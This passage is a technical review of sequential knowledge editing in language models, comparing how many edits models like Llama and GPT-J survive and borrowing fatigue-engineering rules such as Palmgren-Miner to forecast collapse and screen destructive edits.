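The number of edits a model survives is useful for forecasting only if the edits work. MEND, which uses a separately trained network to predict weight changes, left Llama-2-7B with an MMLU score of 0.4571 after 1,000 edits, against 0.4587 before. The score may have held up because few of the edits worked. Gupta and colleagues found that on GPT-J, MEND could not reliably make a series of edits and almost immediately lost the ones it had made. PMET's survival through many edits on Llama-2 may have a similar explanation, since Li and colleagues focused on general ability and set edit success aside. Any table used for forecasting needs to show edit success beside the number of edits survived.

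Some of their figures also look unreliable. GRACE stores edits in an added module and leaves the original weights unchanged, but their table lists Llama-2-7B at 0 on every benchmark after 100 GRACE edits. The same table lists a GSM8K score of 0.8860 after 20 edits, six times the unedited model's score, which is presumably a misprint. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that specificity was 88.39% after 10,000 GRACE edits to Llama-3, barely below the unedited model's.

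### How much the dataset matters

Nearly all of these edit counts come from CounterFact, which contains invented facts to which the model assigns a low probability. Gupta and colleagues consider ZsRE easier for the model to learn, and at least one comparison supports this. Zhang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3 from each dataset, in batches of 100. At the end, 90.57% of the ZsRE edits still worked. With CounterFact, success on paraphrased questions was 56.9% and locality was 52.31%, both close to the 50% that a ruined model would get.

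Real corrections, which are true, may not damage a model any more slowly than CounterFact's false edits do. On WikiBio, where the edits are biographical facts, MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT all had an edit success of 0 after only 306 edits. This doesn't prove that biographical edits do more harm, because WikiBio scoring is probably stricter than CounterFact's comparison of two answers. But anyone maintaining a model should measure how many edits it survives using the sort of facts they expect to edit.

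### Whether one edit is a unit of load

The equivalent of a load cycle could be one edited fact or one editing step, since an editor can write several hundred facts in a single step. Llama-3-8B collapsed by 400 edits when MEMIT wrote one fact per step. When MEMIT wrote 100 facts per step, edit success and GLUE scores stayed stable for about 1,000 edits and had fallen almost to zero by 2,000. The batched run therefore lasted at least two and a half times as long measured in facts, but only 10 to 20 steps, so the model's life wasn't constant in either unit. Different failure criteria probably don't explain this, because editing and general ability declined together in the batched run.

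The simplest solution is to measure the model's life separately for steps of one fact and steps of 100 facts. On the figures above, a batch of 100 uses 5% to 10% of the model's life, while writing the same 100 facts one by one uses at least 25%. A maintainer who uses MEMIT and can wait should therefore save up corrections and write them together.

The evidence for the same effect is weaker for AlphaEdit. Anand lists extra runs on Qwen labelled "b50" and "b200", which are probably batch sizes. After 1,000 edits, MMLU was 0.2275 in the b50 run, 0.2750 in the main run, which probably used batches of 100, and 0.5750 in the b200 run. If those batch sizes are right, the score rose with batch size, but the order of the edits alone moved it by up to 0.27 in the main set-up, so a single run at each size cannot establish much.

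Batch size may hardly matter for an editor that is already stable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues developed Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), which rescales each new value vector to a typical length measured on the unedited model, and they usually combine it with AlphaEdit. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, edit success was 98.85% at one fact per step and 98.64% at 500. But on the much smaller GPT-2 XL, edit success on ZsRE rose from 72.38% at one fact per step to 97.07% at 500.

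They report a similar gap for Qwen on ZsRE, 72.15% against 98.48%, but this gap is doubtful because elsewhere in the paper the one-fact version scores 96.84% on the same model and dataset after 19,086 edits. The success rate could in principle recover that much as editing continues, but an error or an unreported difference in set-up seems more likely.

### AlphaEdit on Qwen: 1,000 edits or 20,000

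The largest disagreement in the table concerns AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B. In two of Anand's three runs, the model scored at or near chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 20,877 edits from the same dataset and finished with 84.59% edit success, 58.41% generalization and 68.96% specificity. Those figures give a combined score of about 69, above the failure threshold of 60.

Both results could be correct, because the two papers use different criteria and a model's MMLU score can collapse while its edits still succeed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did track Qwen's performance on language-understanding tasks, and it fell more with earlier editing methods than with NAS, especially late in the run.

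Still, the difference in criteria is probably not the whole explanation, because their edited Qwen seems to work too well. Its text was not repetitive and matched reference passages better than the unedited model's text did. One of Anand's failed models had a perplexity of 1,766 on ordinary text after a twentieth as many edits, which suggests much more general damage.

Two differences in set-up should have favoured Anand's model. Anand probably edited in batches, which seems to let a model survive more edits, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues edited one fact at a time. Anand also used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues appear to have used the base version. Li and colleagues concluded that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly, but their results are mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, base Mistral-7B scored 0.2456 on MMLU and the instruction-tuned version scored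 0.

The more likely causes are the software and the statistics it used. Anand ran AlphaEdit through EasyEdit, a toolkit of many editors, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran the official code. To save computing time, Anand also estimated the key statistics from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. AlphaEdit uses these statistics to decide which directions are safe to write in, so a rougher estimate could let it overwrite things it should protect. MEMIT used the same reduced statistics and did little harm to Qwen's MMLU score, so they do not cause severe damage with every editor.

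Running MMLU on the model with 20,877 edits and repeating Anand's runs with 100,000 samples would settle most of this, and both would take fairly little compute. Until then, a forecaster should assume that a published count of survived edits applies only to the implementation of the editor that produced it, and measure it again after changing the code or the settings.

### Whether larger models last longer

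Li and colleagues also concluded that editing causes fewer side effects in larger models, but their results do not support this. They tested six models from Pythia, an open family whose models range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models have similar designs and training data, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of size.

| Pythia model | MMLU before editing | After 10 ROME edits | After 50 ROME edits |
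|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.2435 | 0 | 0 |
| 410M | 0.2614 | 0 | 0 |
| 1B | 0.2552 | 0.2547 | 0.0017 |
| 2.8B | 0.2800 | 0.2272 | 0.0001 |
| 6.9B | 0.2565 | 0.0189 | 0 |
| 12B | 0.2621 | 0.0263 | 0 |

The middle-sized models did best after ten edits, and all six models were ruined after 50. With MEMIT, MMLU scores barely changed at any size, even after 100 edits. But every Pythia model scored close to chance before editing, so MMLU could show only whether a model still produced answers, not whether it had lost knowledge. The MEMIT results for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are identical in all twelve figures, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

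Comparisons between unrelated models suggest the opposite. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, survived four to seven times as many edits as Llama-3, with 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking with batches of 100. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, success on paraphrased questions was 86.76% on GPT-J and 56.9% on Llama-3. But these models differ in much more than size. For example, Llama-3 was trained on far more text, which may leave less room in its weights for new facts. Among the models that Ma and colleagues edited (GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B), the larger ones are also newer, so the effect of size can't be isolated there either. Since there is no good evidence that size helps or hurts, forecasters have no good reason to consider it when estimating how many edits a model will survive.

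### Runs of 20,000 edits and more

Some recent methods last far longer than MEMIT. With NAS, Llama-3 went through all 20,877 CounterFact edits without collapsing and finished with 97.95% edit success. Performance on most language-understanding tasks stayed stable, although paraphrase recognition clearly declined. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also made 32,541 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to the Wikidata database, and finished with 80.45% edit success.

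Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, removes from each update the parts that would disturb the strongest directions of the original weights. When editors were combined with REVIVE, Llama-3 kept on average 86.34% of its GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. The 20,000-edit results in the paper's main text cover editing quality and fluency, so there is less evidence about general ability after that many edits.

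These are real advances, but "stable" here means only that the model did not collapse. For Llama-3 with NAS, specificity was 89.79% before editing, 64.62% after 10,000 edits and 60.44% after 20,877. By then the model had lost about three quarters of its lead over a ruined model, which scores 50%, and its specificity was still falling. GPT-J declined similarly, from 83.71% to 67.00% and then 60.75%. Someone who cares about neighbouring facts might reasonably say that both models had failed before the last edit.

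The surviving runs also give only a lower limit on how many edits a model can survive. Engineers call a metal sample that outlasts a fatigue test a run-out, and record its life as greater than the number of cycles applied. In one WikiBigEdit run, ENCORE, an editor that limits the growth of the weights, collapsed at around 25,000 edits and had an average score of 3.83% by 32,541. If the experiment had stopped at 20,000, ENCORE would have looked like another editor without a limit. In a damage sum, a life of "more than 20,000" edits gives only an upper bound on the share of life that each edit uses.

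### Models that these experiments leave out

The largest model in these experiments is Pythia-12B, and the newest is Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024. Both are small and old by the standards of December 2026. The longest runs use models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, so even a cautious extrapolation to a frontier model would have to account for large differences in size, training and design.

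A model's design could raise or lower the number of edits it survives. Many recent large models split each feed-forward block into separate "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. An edit to one expert might disturb fewer unrelated facts. But if the same subject is routed to different experts in different contexts, the editor might have to write the fact several times, and each copy would change the model's weights further.

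Frontier models also do longer tasks than any of these experiments tested, and a small amount of damage matters more on a long task. Suppose that editing raises a model's chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 0.5% per step. The change would be hard to detect in a one-step test, but the chance of completing a 200-step task would fall from about 82% to 37%. A model used for such tasks could therefore become unusable after far fewer edits than its developer would predict from MMLU or GLUE scores, so the developer would need to test it on tasks of realistic length.

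## Screening for single edits that destroy a model

Adding up the damage from each edit makes sense only if models fail from the combined effect of many edits. In some published tests of ROME, the model failed because of a single edit that would also have ruined an unedited model. Suppose a model can take 5,000 ordinary edits, but on average one edit in 1,000 is fatal by itself. Test runs would then last about 993 edits on average, and a forecaster who blamed accumulated damage for these failures would estimate the damage from an ordinary edit at about five times its true value.

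Aircraft engineers avoid this mistake by treating overload, in which a single load exceeds a part's strength, separately from fatigue. US federal regulations (eCFR) for small aeroplanes have one section on structural strength and another on durability. For large helicopters, they let a manufacturer prove strength by applying the ultimate load, the largest the structure has to bear, for at least three seconds. A fatigue rule in a document from the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) instead requires evidence that a structure can take the varying loads of its whole service life without detectable cracks.

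### The hard subset of CounterFact

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that a single edit can make a language model collapse. They edited three models with one CounterFact fact at a time, restoring the original weights after each edit, and used perplexity to detect collapse. Of the 21,919 facts they tested with ROME, 77 collapsed GPT-2-XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama-2-7B. The most badly damaged version of GPT-J scored 0.5185 on PIQA, barely above guessing, and could no longer predict the last word of any passage in LAMBADA. Yang and colleagues reported no single-edit collapses for MEMIT, MEND or a constrained form of fine-tuning.

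The three lists overlap and together contain 107 different facts, which became a test set called HardCF. The edits look harmless. One changes the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM, and another changes Spain's location to Antarctica. On GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. On Llama-2, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

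Yang and colleagues then made all 107 hard edits in sequence and, separately, 107 ordinary ones. On the hard set, the model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits for nearly every combination of editor and model. The exceptions were MEMIT on GPT-2-XL, where most of the edits failed, and fine-tuning on GPT-J, where perplexity rose from 50 to 269. On the ordinary set, ROME left Llama-2's perplexity almost unchanged, but fine-tuning and MEND collapsed models much as they had on the hard set.

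For ROME, the sequential test adds little, because 77 of the 107 edits destroy GPT-2-XL on their own and a random order would usually reach one of them within the first two edits. The MEMIT result is more informative, because no single MEMIT edit had collapsed a model, yet a few dozen hard ones together collapsed GPT-J and Llama-2. With MEMIT, these edits seem to do heavy damage without being enough to collapse a model individually. A damage sum could treat them as a separate kind of edit, of which a model can take relatively few before it fails.

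### How a tiny denominator ruins a model

Two teams independently traced ROME's collapses to a fault in its code: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. As published, ROME uses the averaged key k throughout. The code did so in some places, but in others it used k₀, the key for the original prompt with no random text in front. The update became

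$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_0}$$

The correct denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive because it is the squared length of k after reweighting. The faulty denominator can be very close to zero because it measures the overlap between two different vectors.

For most subjects the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. It becomes harmful when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. GPT-2-XL and GPT-J process text from left to right, so the first token has no preceding context, and its internal representation is unlike that of any later token. In GPT-2-XL's edited layer, the keys of first tokens lay on average 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. If a prompt begins with "China", k₀ comes from this tight cluster, while k comes from texts in which "China" appears later, and the two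 groups of keys hardly overlap. Longer subjects don't have this problem because ROME takes the key from the subject's last token.

In GPT-2-XL, Yang and colleagues found that the denominator averaged 9.60 in ordinary edits and 0.04 in those that caused collapse, while the numerator only doubled. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator suggests that a destructive update was about 500 times the usual size. If an unrelated fact has a key q for which kᵀC⁻¹q is 1, a denominator of 10 shifts its output by a tenth of the intended change, which may be harmless, but a denominator of 0.04 shifts it by 25 times the intended change.

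The edit can still pass a test that uses the original prompt, because multiplying the faulty W' by k₀ cancels the small denominator and gives exactly v_new.

Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 place a special token before every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too, which is good evidence that the subject's position matters. Yang and colleagues did not explain why a final full stop causes problems for Llama-2.

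### The repair

Both teams repaired ROME by using the same key throughout. With the averaged key, the highest perplexity among Yang and colleagues' GPT-2-XL collapse cases fell from 26,085 to 70.71, close to the unedited model's 68.77. The repair also worked on Llama-2's unexplained cases.

However, the repaired edits often failed. On GPT-2-XL's collapse cases, edit success was only 5.19%, because the repaired matrix stores the new value under k, while a prompt that begins with the subject still produces k₀. Putting random text in front of the prompt raised edit success to 100%, although success on paraphrased questions reached only 16.88%. The failure on prompts that begin with the subject probably matters less in a chat model, where other text normally precedes the user's question.

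Gupta and colleagues tested the repair over 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J. They compared the original code with r-ROME, which uses only the averaged key, and p-ROME, which uses only the original prompt's key.

| After 5,000 edits | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 62.43% | 97.92% | 99.94% |
| Success on paraphrases | 59.12% | 96.23% | 94.05% |
| Locality | 52.05% | 59.52% | 52.57% |

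With r-ROME, the sudden collapses disappeared, but the model still deteriorated gradually. Its locality score had fallen about 70% of the way from that of the unedited GPT-J to that of a ruined model. The updates also grew steadily larger, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines over long runs.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, separated the two kinds of damage in another way. Over 1,024 ROME edits, the weight norm jumped at particular facts, whatever the order of the edits, and the same facts caused a jump on a fresh model. When they removed those facts, the norm still grew, but smoothly. A cumulative-damage model might be able to forecast this smooth growth.

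They blamed the jumps on ROME's fixed choice of layer, arguing that the model stores these facts elsewhere. The mismatched keys explain most of the jumps better, since the repair works without changing the layer. But two of the eleven facts they list for GPT-2-XL don't fit the usual pattern. One has the subject "Thorleif Haug", and the other asks for the official language of Kalajoki, a name that comes late in the prompt. They chose the list partly by hand, so these two may be mistakes, but there could also be a second cause.

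### The fault in 2026

The original code is still in circulation. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for inspecting edits and uses it to check the explanation on three new facts with GPT-2-XL. An edit that placed China in Antarctica raised perplexity about fiftyfold, and both the denominator and the update size were off by three orders of magnitude. The same edit was normal with r-ROME. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name is longer than one token, caused no trouble, and neither did one that mentioned Germany in the middle of the prompt. All three results matched the explanation, but three facts are too few to establish how common the problem is.

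In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) made 1,000 ROME edits to each of GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, applying every edit to a fresh copy of the model. The same four edits, with the subjects Chicago, Arthur, Moscow and Bay, collapsed both models, a rate of 0.4%. Edit success was 100% on both models, so the destructive edits all counted as successes.

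All four subjects are single words at the start of the prompt, so it seems unnecessary to add Caddeo and colleagues' suggestion that geographical facts are unstable because they share so many connections. They also tried to undo the damage with a second edit that restored the original fact, but all four models remained ruined. For the Arthur edit, this reversal raised perplexity, averaged over GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, from about 28,000 to 18 million. A maintainer should therefore go back to saved weights after a collapse instead of trying to reverse the edit.

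### How the risk grows with the number of edits

Reliability theory has a model for failures of this kind. Cirillo and Hüsler (2010), in *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold*, describe a system that receives shocks of random size. In an extreme-shock model, it fails at the first shock above a threshold, whereas in a cumulative-shock model it fails when the sum of the shocks passes one. *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014) includes the simplest extreme-shock case, in which each shock is fatal with probability p and otherwise harmless. If the shocks are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

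$$P(\text{survive } n \text{ edits}) = (1-p)^n$$

The table compares an invented rate of one destructive edit in 1,000 with the rate Caddeo and colleagues measured and with a rate of one in 10,000.

| Edits | 1 in 10,000 destructive | 1 in 1,000 destructive | 4 in 1,000 destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.007 | Almost 0 |

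If one edit in 1,000 destroys a model, models fail after 1,000 edits on average, but half fail by edit 693. If four in 1,000 do, half fail by edit 173 and about 98% by edit 1,000. This roughly agrees with earlier sequential tests of ROME, in which GPT-2-XL and GPT-J failed after 100 to 1,000 edits.

Harmless edits cause no wear in this model. After 500 of them, the chance of surviving another 500 is the same as it was at the start, so it makes no sense to say that half of the life has gone. Adding fractions of life would give the wrong answer however accurately the forecaster had measured the average life.

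Showing that the risk is low takes many trial edits. If the true rate of destructive edits were 3 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 trials. Seeing none therefore rules out only rates higher than 3 in 1,000, and at that rate a model would have just a 5% chance of surviving 1,000 edits in service.

### A screening rule based on update size

Fortunately, the editor computes the update before writing it, so checking its size costs almost nothing. A workable rule would be:

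1. On a fresh copy of the model, compute the updates for a few hundred ordinary facts and record the median size for each edited layer. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
2. Before each real edit, compute its update from the model's current weights and compare it with those medians.
3. If the update is more than ten times the median in any layer, hold the edit back. Then try a repaired editor or a prompt in which the subject comes later, and measure again.
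4. Save the weights before writing any edit that passes, and check perplexity afterwards.

The threshold of ten times the usual size is a judgement call. It is well below the size of the destructive updates, which were about 500 times the usual size on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J and about 70 times on Llama-2. Measuring size is also more reliable than looking for suspicious wording. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits with one-word subjects at the start of the prompt, only 469 collapsed GPT-2-XL. A ban on such prompts would have blocked many harmless edits and missed the names ending in a full stop.

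The rule compares each update with others from the same editor, so it cannot detect an editor whose ordinary edits are harmful. When Caddeo and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on a single fact, accuracy on neighbouring facts averaged 10.17% afterwards. Perplexity never rose by more than 68%, so the check in step 4 would probably have missed the damage too. The rule also measures an update's size but not its content, and Anand's comparison with random noise showed that content can matter more than size.

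The rule also does not prevent gradual damage from updates of acceptable size. Liu and colleagues argue that limiting each update does not solve the growth of the weights, because the editor can keep writing oversized values. The medians in step 1 should therefore stay fixed. If the maintainer recalculated them during editing, they would rise with the updates, and the rule would gradually stop rejecting anything.

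An edit can also be harmless early in a sequence and fatal later. Cirillo and Hüsler discuss systems in which a large shock that doesn't cause failure lowers the size of the next shock that would. MEMIT's collapses on GPT-J may have happened this way, since no edit caused them on its own. Step 2 detects such an edit if its update has grown, but misses it if the update is the same size as before and the model has become easier to break.

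## Adding up damage edit by edit

Screening removes the edits that would destroy a model on their own. To add up the smaller harm that the others do, a forecaster can try the linear damage rule, which engineers also call the Palmgren-Miner rule. Suppose a metal part receives n₁ cycles of one load, n₂ of another and so on, and that N₁, N₂ and so on are its lives under each load alone. The part should then fail when

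$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i} = \frac{n_1}{N_1}+\frac{n_2}{N_2}+\dots = 1$$

Arvid Palmgren, a Swedish engineer who worked on ball bearings, published the idea in 1924. Milton Miner, an American aircraft engineer, arrived at the same rule in 1945 by relating damage to the net work the metal absorbs. *A Review on Fatigue Life Prediction Methods for Metals* (Santecchia et al., 2016) identifies two assumptions behind the rule: a part fails once it has absorbed a characteristic amount of work, and it absorbs the same amount in every cycle of a given load. Each cycle of that load therefore does the same damage whether the part is new or nearly worn out.

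Suppose a model can take 400 edits of type A or 1,600 of type B before it fails. Under the rule, 200 A edits use up half its life, which leaves room for 800 B edits. The model can take these 200 A edits and 800 B edits in any order.

For a steady stream of edits, the expected life is 1 divided by the average damage per edit. If half the edits are of each type, the expected life is 640 edits, well short of the 1,000 that averaging the two lives would give. The A edits cause four fifths of the damage. Fatemi's *Fatigue from Variable Amplitude Loading* gives a similar example of a ball bearing that lasts 200 million cycles under a load of 1 kilonewton and 30 million under 2 kilonewtons. If the heavier load acts for a tenth of the time, the bearing should last about 130 million cycles, with the heavier load causing 43% of the damage.

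### When the rule is exact

A cubic decline shared by all kinds of edit, as in the earlier example, is only one case in which the rule is exact. Let D be the damage, from 0 for the unedited model to 1 at the failure threshold, and let s be the kind of edit. Suppose damage grows with the number of edits n at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dn} = f(D)\,g(s)$$

Here f(D) describes how vulnerable the model is at its present level of damage, and is the same function for every kind of edit. The factor g(s) describes how harmful a kind of edit is, and stays the same throughout the model's life. Dividing by f(D) and adding up over the whole run gives

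$$\int_0^1 \frac{dD}{f(D)} = \sum_i g(s_i)\,n_i$$

The left side is a fixed number, K, as long as f is positive and the integral is finite. A model that receives only edits of kind i fails after Nᵢ = K/g(sᵢ) edits, so g(sᵢ) = K/Nᵢ. Substituting this into the equation gives K = K Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ, so the life fractions nᵢ/Nᵢ sum to 1.

However sharply the path to failure curves, 200 A edits still leave room for exactly 800 B edits. If f(D) is e¹⁰ᴰ, for example, the model shows only 7% of the fatal damage halfway through its life and 23% with a tenth of its life left. More than half of the damage comes in the last 1%, which looks like a sudden collapse on a graph.

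The rule requires some scale of damage on which every edit of a given kind adds the same amount, regardless of when it is made. This need not be the scale used to measure damage. This matters because Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that edits get larger as the edited matrix grows. The rule still holds if that growth makes all kinds of edit more harmful by the same factor, because f(D) accounts for it, but not if hard edits grow faster than easy ones.

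The condition also works in reverse, provided that the single number D is all that matters about the model's state. Let x_A(D) be the fraction of its life that a model has used when A edits alone have brought the damage to D, and define x_B(D) in the same way. If the maintainer switches from A to B at that point, the model has 1 − x_B(D) of a B life left. The life fractions at failure then sum to

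$$1 + x_A(D) - x_B(D)$$

The sum equals 1 at every switching point only if the two curves coincide. In the earlier example of a straight curve and a cubic one, the fractions were 0.5 and 0.79, so the sum came to 0.71. A forecaster can therefore check part of the rule without mixing kinds of edit, by plotting each kind's damage against the fraction of its life used. Any horizontal gap between the curves shows how far off the rule will be.

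### The rule's record in metals

Miner tested the rule on an aluminium alloy, with several types of specimen and combinations of loads, and concluded that it made "a simple and conservative analysis" possible. But the damage sums at failure in his tests ranged from 0.61 to 1.45, according to the engineering reference site Engineers Edge, although others quote 0.7 to 2.2. A sum below 1 means that the part broke sooner than the rule predicted. Later researchers found sums from 0.18 to 23, mostly between 0.5 and 2. The extremes seem to come from tests that applied all the heavy loads before the light ones or the reverse.

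The rule can also be very inaccurate under irregular loads, which are closer to real service. *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals* (Hectors and De Waele, 2021) cites a review of test programmes in which the rule often overestimated life under random loads by a factor of ten or more, which corresponds to a damage sum of 0.1 or less at failure. In another comparison the paper cites, the rule overestimated life by 37% on average. A version that splits each life into two phases and applies a linear rule to each reduced this to 12%.

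The rule is especially unreliable for small loads. If a metal has a fatigue limit, a steady load below it never causes failure, so N is infinite and cycles at that load add nothing to the sum. But Fatemi notes that the limit may disappear when loads vary and the largest exceed it. One explanation is that large loads start or extend cracks that small loads can then lengthen.

Engineers have tried to correct for this by extending the S-N curve below the limit, either at its original slope or at a shallower one. Suppose life varies with the inverse fifth power of stress and the curve reaches the limit at 10 million cycles. At half the limit, the original slope gives a life of 320 million cycles, and the common shallower slope gives about 5 billion. Hectors and De Waele report that both corrections still tend to overestimate life in most tests with varying loads.

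A forecaster could make the same mistake with a model that had not failed by the end of its editing run. If the forecaster treated its life as infinite, they would count edits like those in the run as harmless in every stream, even one in which harder edits had already weakened the model.

Despite this record, standards for steel buildings and offshore structures still use the linear rule. According to Fatemi, this is because the rule is simple and no alternative agrees better with data from many different tests. In one comparison on notched samples of a hard steel, obvious cracks appeared after 22 to 30 repetitions of a load history. A calculation that ignored the order of the loads predicted 69 repetitions, and one that included it predicted 10. The more elaborate calculation was safer because it predicted cracks too early, but it was not much more accurate.

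Engineers allow for the error by keeping the damage sum well below 1. Guidance for welded joints often sets the limit at 0.5, or at 0.2 if the average load fluctuates too. Santecchia and colleagues describe a more precise approach, Schütz and Heuler's "relative Miner rule". The engineer tests a part under a representative mixture of loads, records the damage sum at which it fails, and uses that number in place of 1 for similar mixtures.

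This correction would be easy to apply to editing. Suppose the stream with equal numbers of A and B edits fails after 448 edits instead of the predicted 640, a damage sum of 0.7. For a stream with three A edits to every B, the plain rule predicts failure after 492 edits, and the corrected forecast is 345. The correction is less reliable the less the two streams resemble each other, and Sonsino (2005) writes that the wide scatter in real damage sums is "not entirely understood". Sonsino therefore considers tests under realistic mixtures of loads indispensable for safety. *The significance of variable amplitude fatigue testing* adds that a metal's strength under constant loads may be a poor guide, even qualitatively, to its strength under varying ones. Most published editing runs resemble constant-load tests, because each run draws all its facts from one dataset.

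### A linear law for distorted representations

The additive law that Ren and colleagues derived for edits concerns hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. They recorded these lists for 100,000 pieces of ordinary text. In some directions the numbers varied a lot from text to text, and in others they hardly varied at all. The singular value σ measures this variation, and the typical size of the signal in a direction is σ/√m, where m is the number of texts. If an edit shifts the representation by c along that direction, the relative distortion is

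$$R = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,|c|}{\sigma}$$

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the typical signal is about 16 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. A shift of 0.1 would be negligible in the strongest direction, but in the weakest it would be more than 800,000 times the typical signal.

The shifts from successive edits add up, so if each one has about the same size and sense, distortion in a weak direction grows in proportion to the number of edits, T:

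$$R_T \approx T\,R_1$$

This holds only if each edit is small enough that its effect is proportional to the change in the weights, the directions stay fixed, and the edits reinforce one another. Ren and colleagues present that last condition as the worst case. They plot R at several stages of editing and report that it rises, but do not test whether the rise is linear.

If the model failed at a fixed value of R, this law would imply the Palmgren-Miner rule, since each kind of edit would add a fixed amount of distortion. The rule would also hold on average if the shifts were completely unrelated. R would then grow only with the square root of the number of edits, but R² would rise by a fixed average amount with each edit, which is enough for the rule to hold.

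The assumption of fixed directions fails during long runs. Ren and colleagues compared the main directions in layer 30 before and after editing, on a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside the edit success they report for it.

| Edits | AlphaEdit: top 10 directions | AlphaEdit: top 100 directions | AlphaEdit: edit success | ROME: top 10 directions | ROME: top 100 directions | ROME: edit success |
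|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.83 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.83 | 0.971 | 0.893 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.83 | 0.274 | 0.004 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.83 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.994 | 0.966 | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.990 | 0.813 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.552 | 0.74 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

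With ROME, the strongest directions survived ten edits but had mostly disappeared by 20, just as edit success was collapsing. After that point, adding up shifts along the original directions is of little use for describing the model. AlphaEdit kept the ten strongest directions nearly intact for 1,000 edits, but the top 100 deteriorated. The linear law concerns the weakest directions, which Ren and colleagues found to be even less stable.

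However, the paper's measurements of the weak directions look unreliable. For the top 2,000 directions under AlphaEdit, alignment was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two, 0.936 after three and 0.002 after four. Real drift is unlikely to reverse like that. The paper describes the figure as the cosine of the smallest angle between the two sets of directions, but that cosine cannot fall as the sets grow, and the reported values mostly do. The reported values probably reflect the worst-aligned directions, in which case a value near 0 could mean that only one direction out of 2,000 has moved.

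After a single edit, the measured shift in layer 30 averaged 9.00 for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, although the three methods compute their updates differently. In layer 31, it averaged 0.05, 0.03 and 0.53 respectively. The close agreement in layer 30 and the sudden drop after it suggest that much of the shift came from how the researchers recorded the representations.

Even if the measurements are right, R in the weakest direction would be a strange damage variable. One AlphaEdit edit raised it to about 886,000 in layer 30, and R exceeded 1 in all but one of the layer's 4,096 directions, yet the model still worked. Ren and colleagues say that a large R indicates structural risk but does not directly imply failure.

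### Whether distortion predicts failure

Ren and colleagues related distortion to performance by taking the median R across directions, averaging it over the edited layers, and comparing that average with editing scores at successive checkpoints. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 means that scores always fell as distortion rose. Portability is the share of correct answers to questions that require reasoning from an edited fact.

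| Score | MEMIT | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.20 |
| Success on paraphrases | −0.42 | −0.86 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.73 | −0.91 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.81 | −0.86 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and mostly strong for MEMIT. For AlphaEdit, none is statistically significant, and the largest has the wrong sign. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's restrictions on its updates may explain this. R is therefore little help in predicting failure with AlphaEdit, the editor whose models last longest.

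The strong correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. The p-values imply only about nine checkpoints per editor, and almost anything that rises steadily during a single run will correlate with a score that falls. The number of edits does too. Its rank correlation with edit success, calculated from the scores Ren and colleagues publish for eight checkpoints on Llama-3.1-8B, is −0.90 for MEMIT, −0.91 for ROME and −0.68 for AlphaEdit. These checkpoints may not exactly match those used for R, but there is no sign here that R predicts failure better than the number of edits does. All four scores also measure editing quality, so the correlations don't show whether R tracks general capability.

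### Interference between pairs of edits

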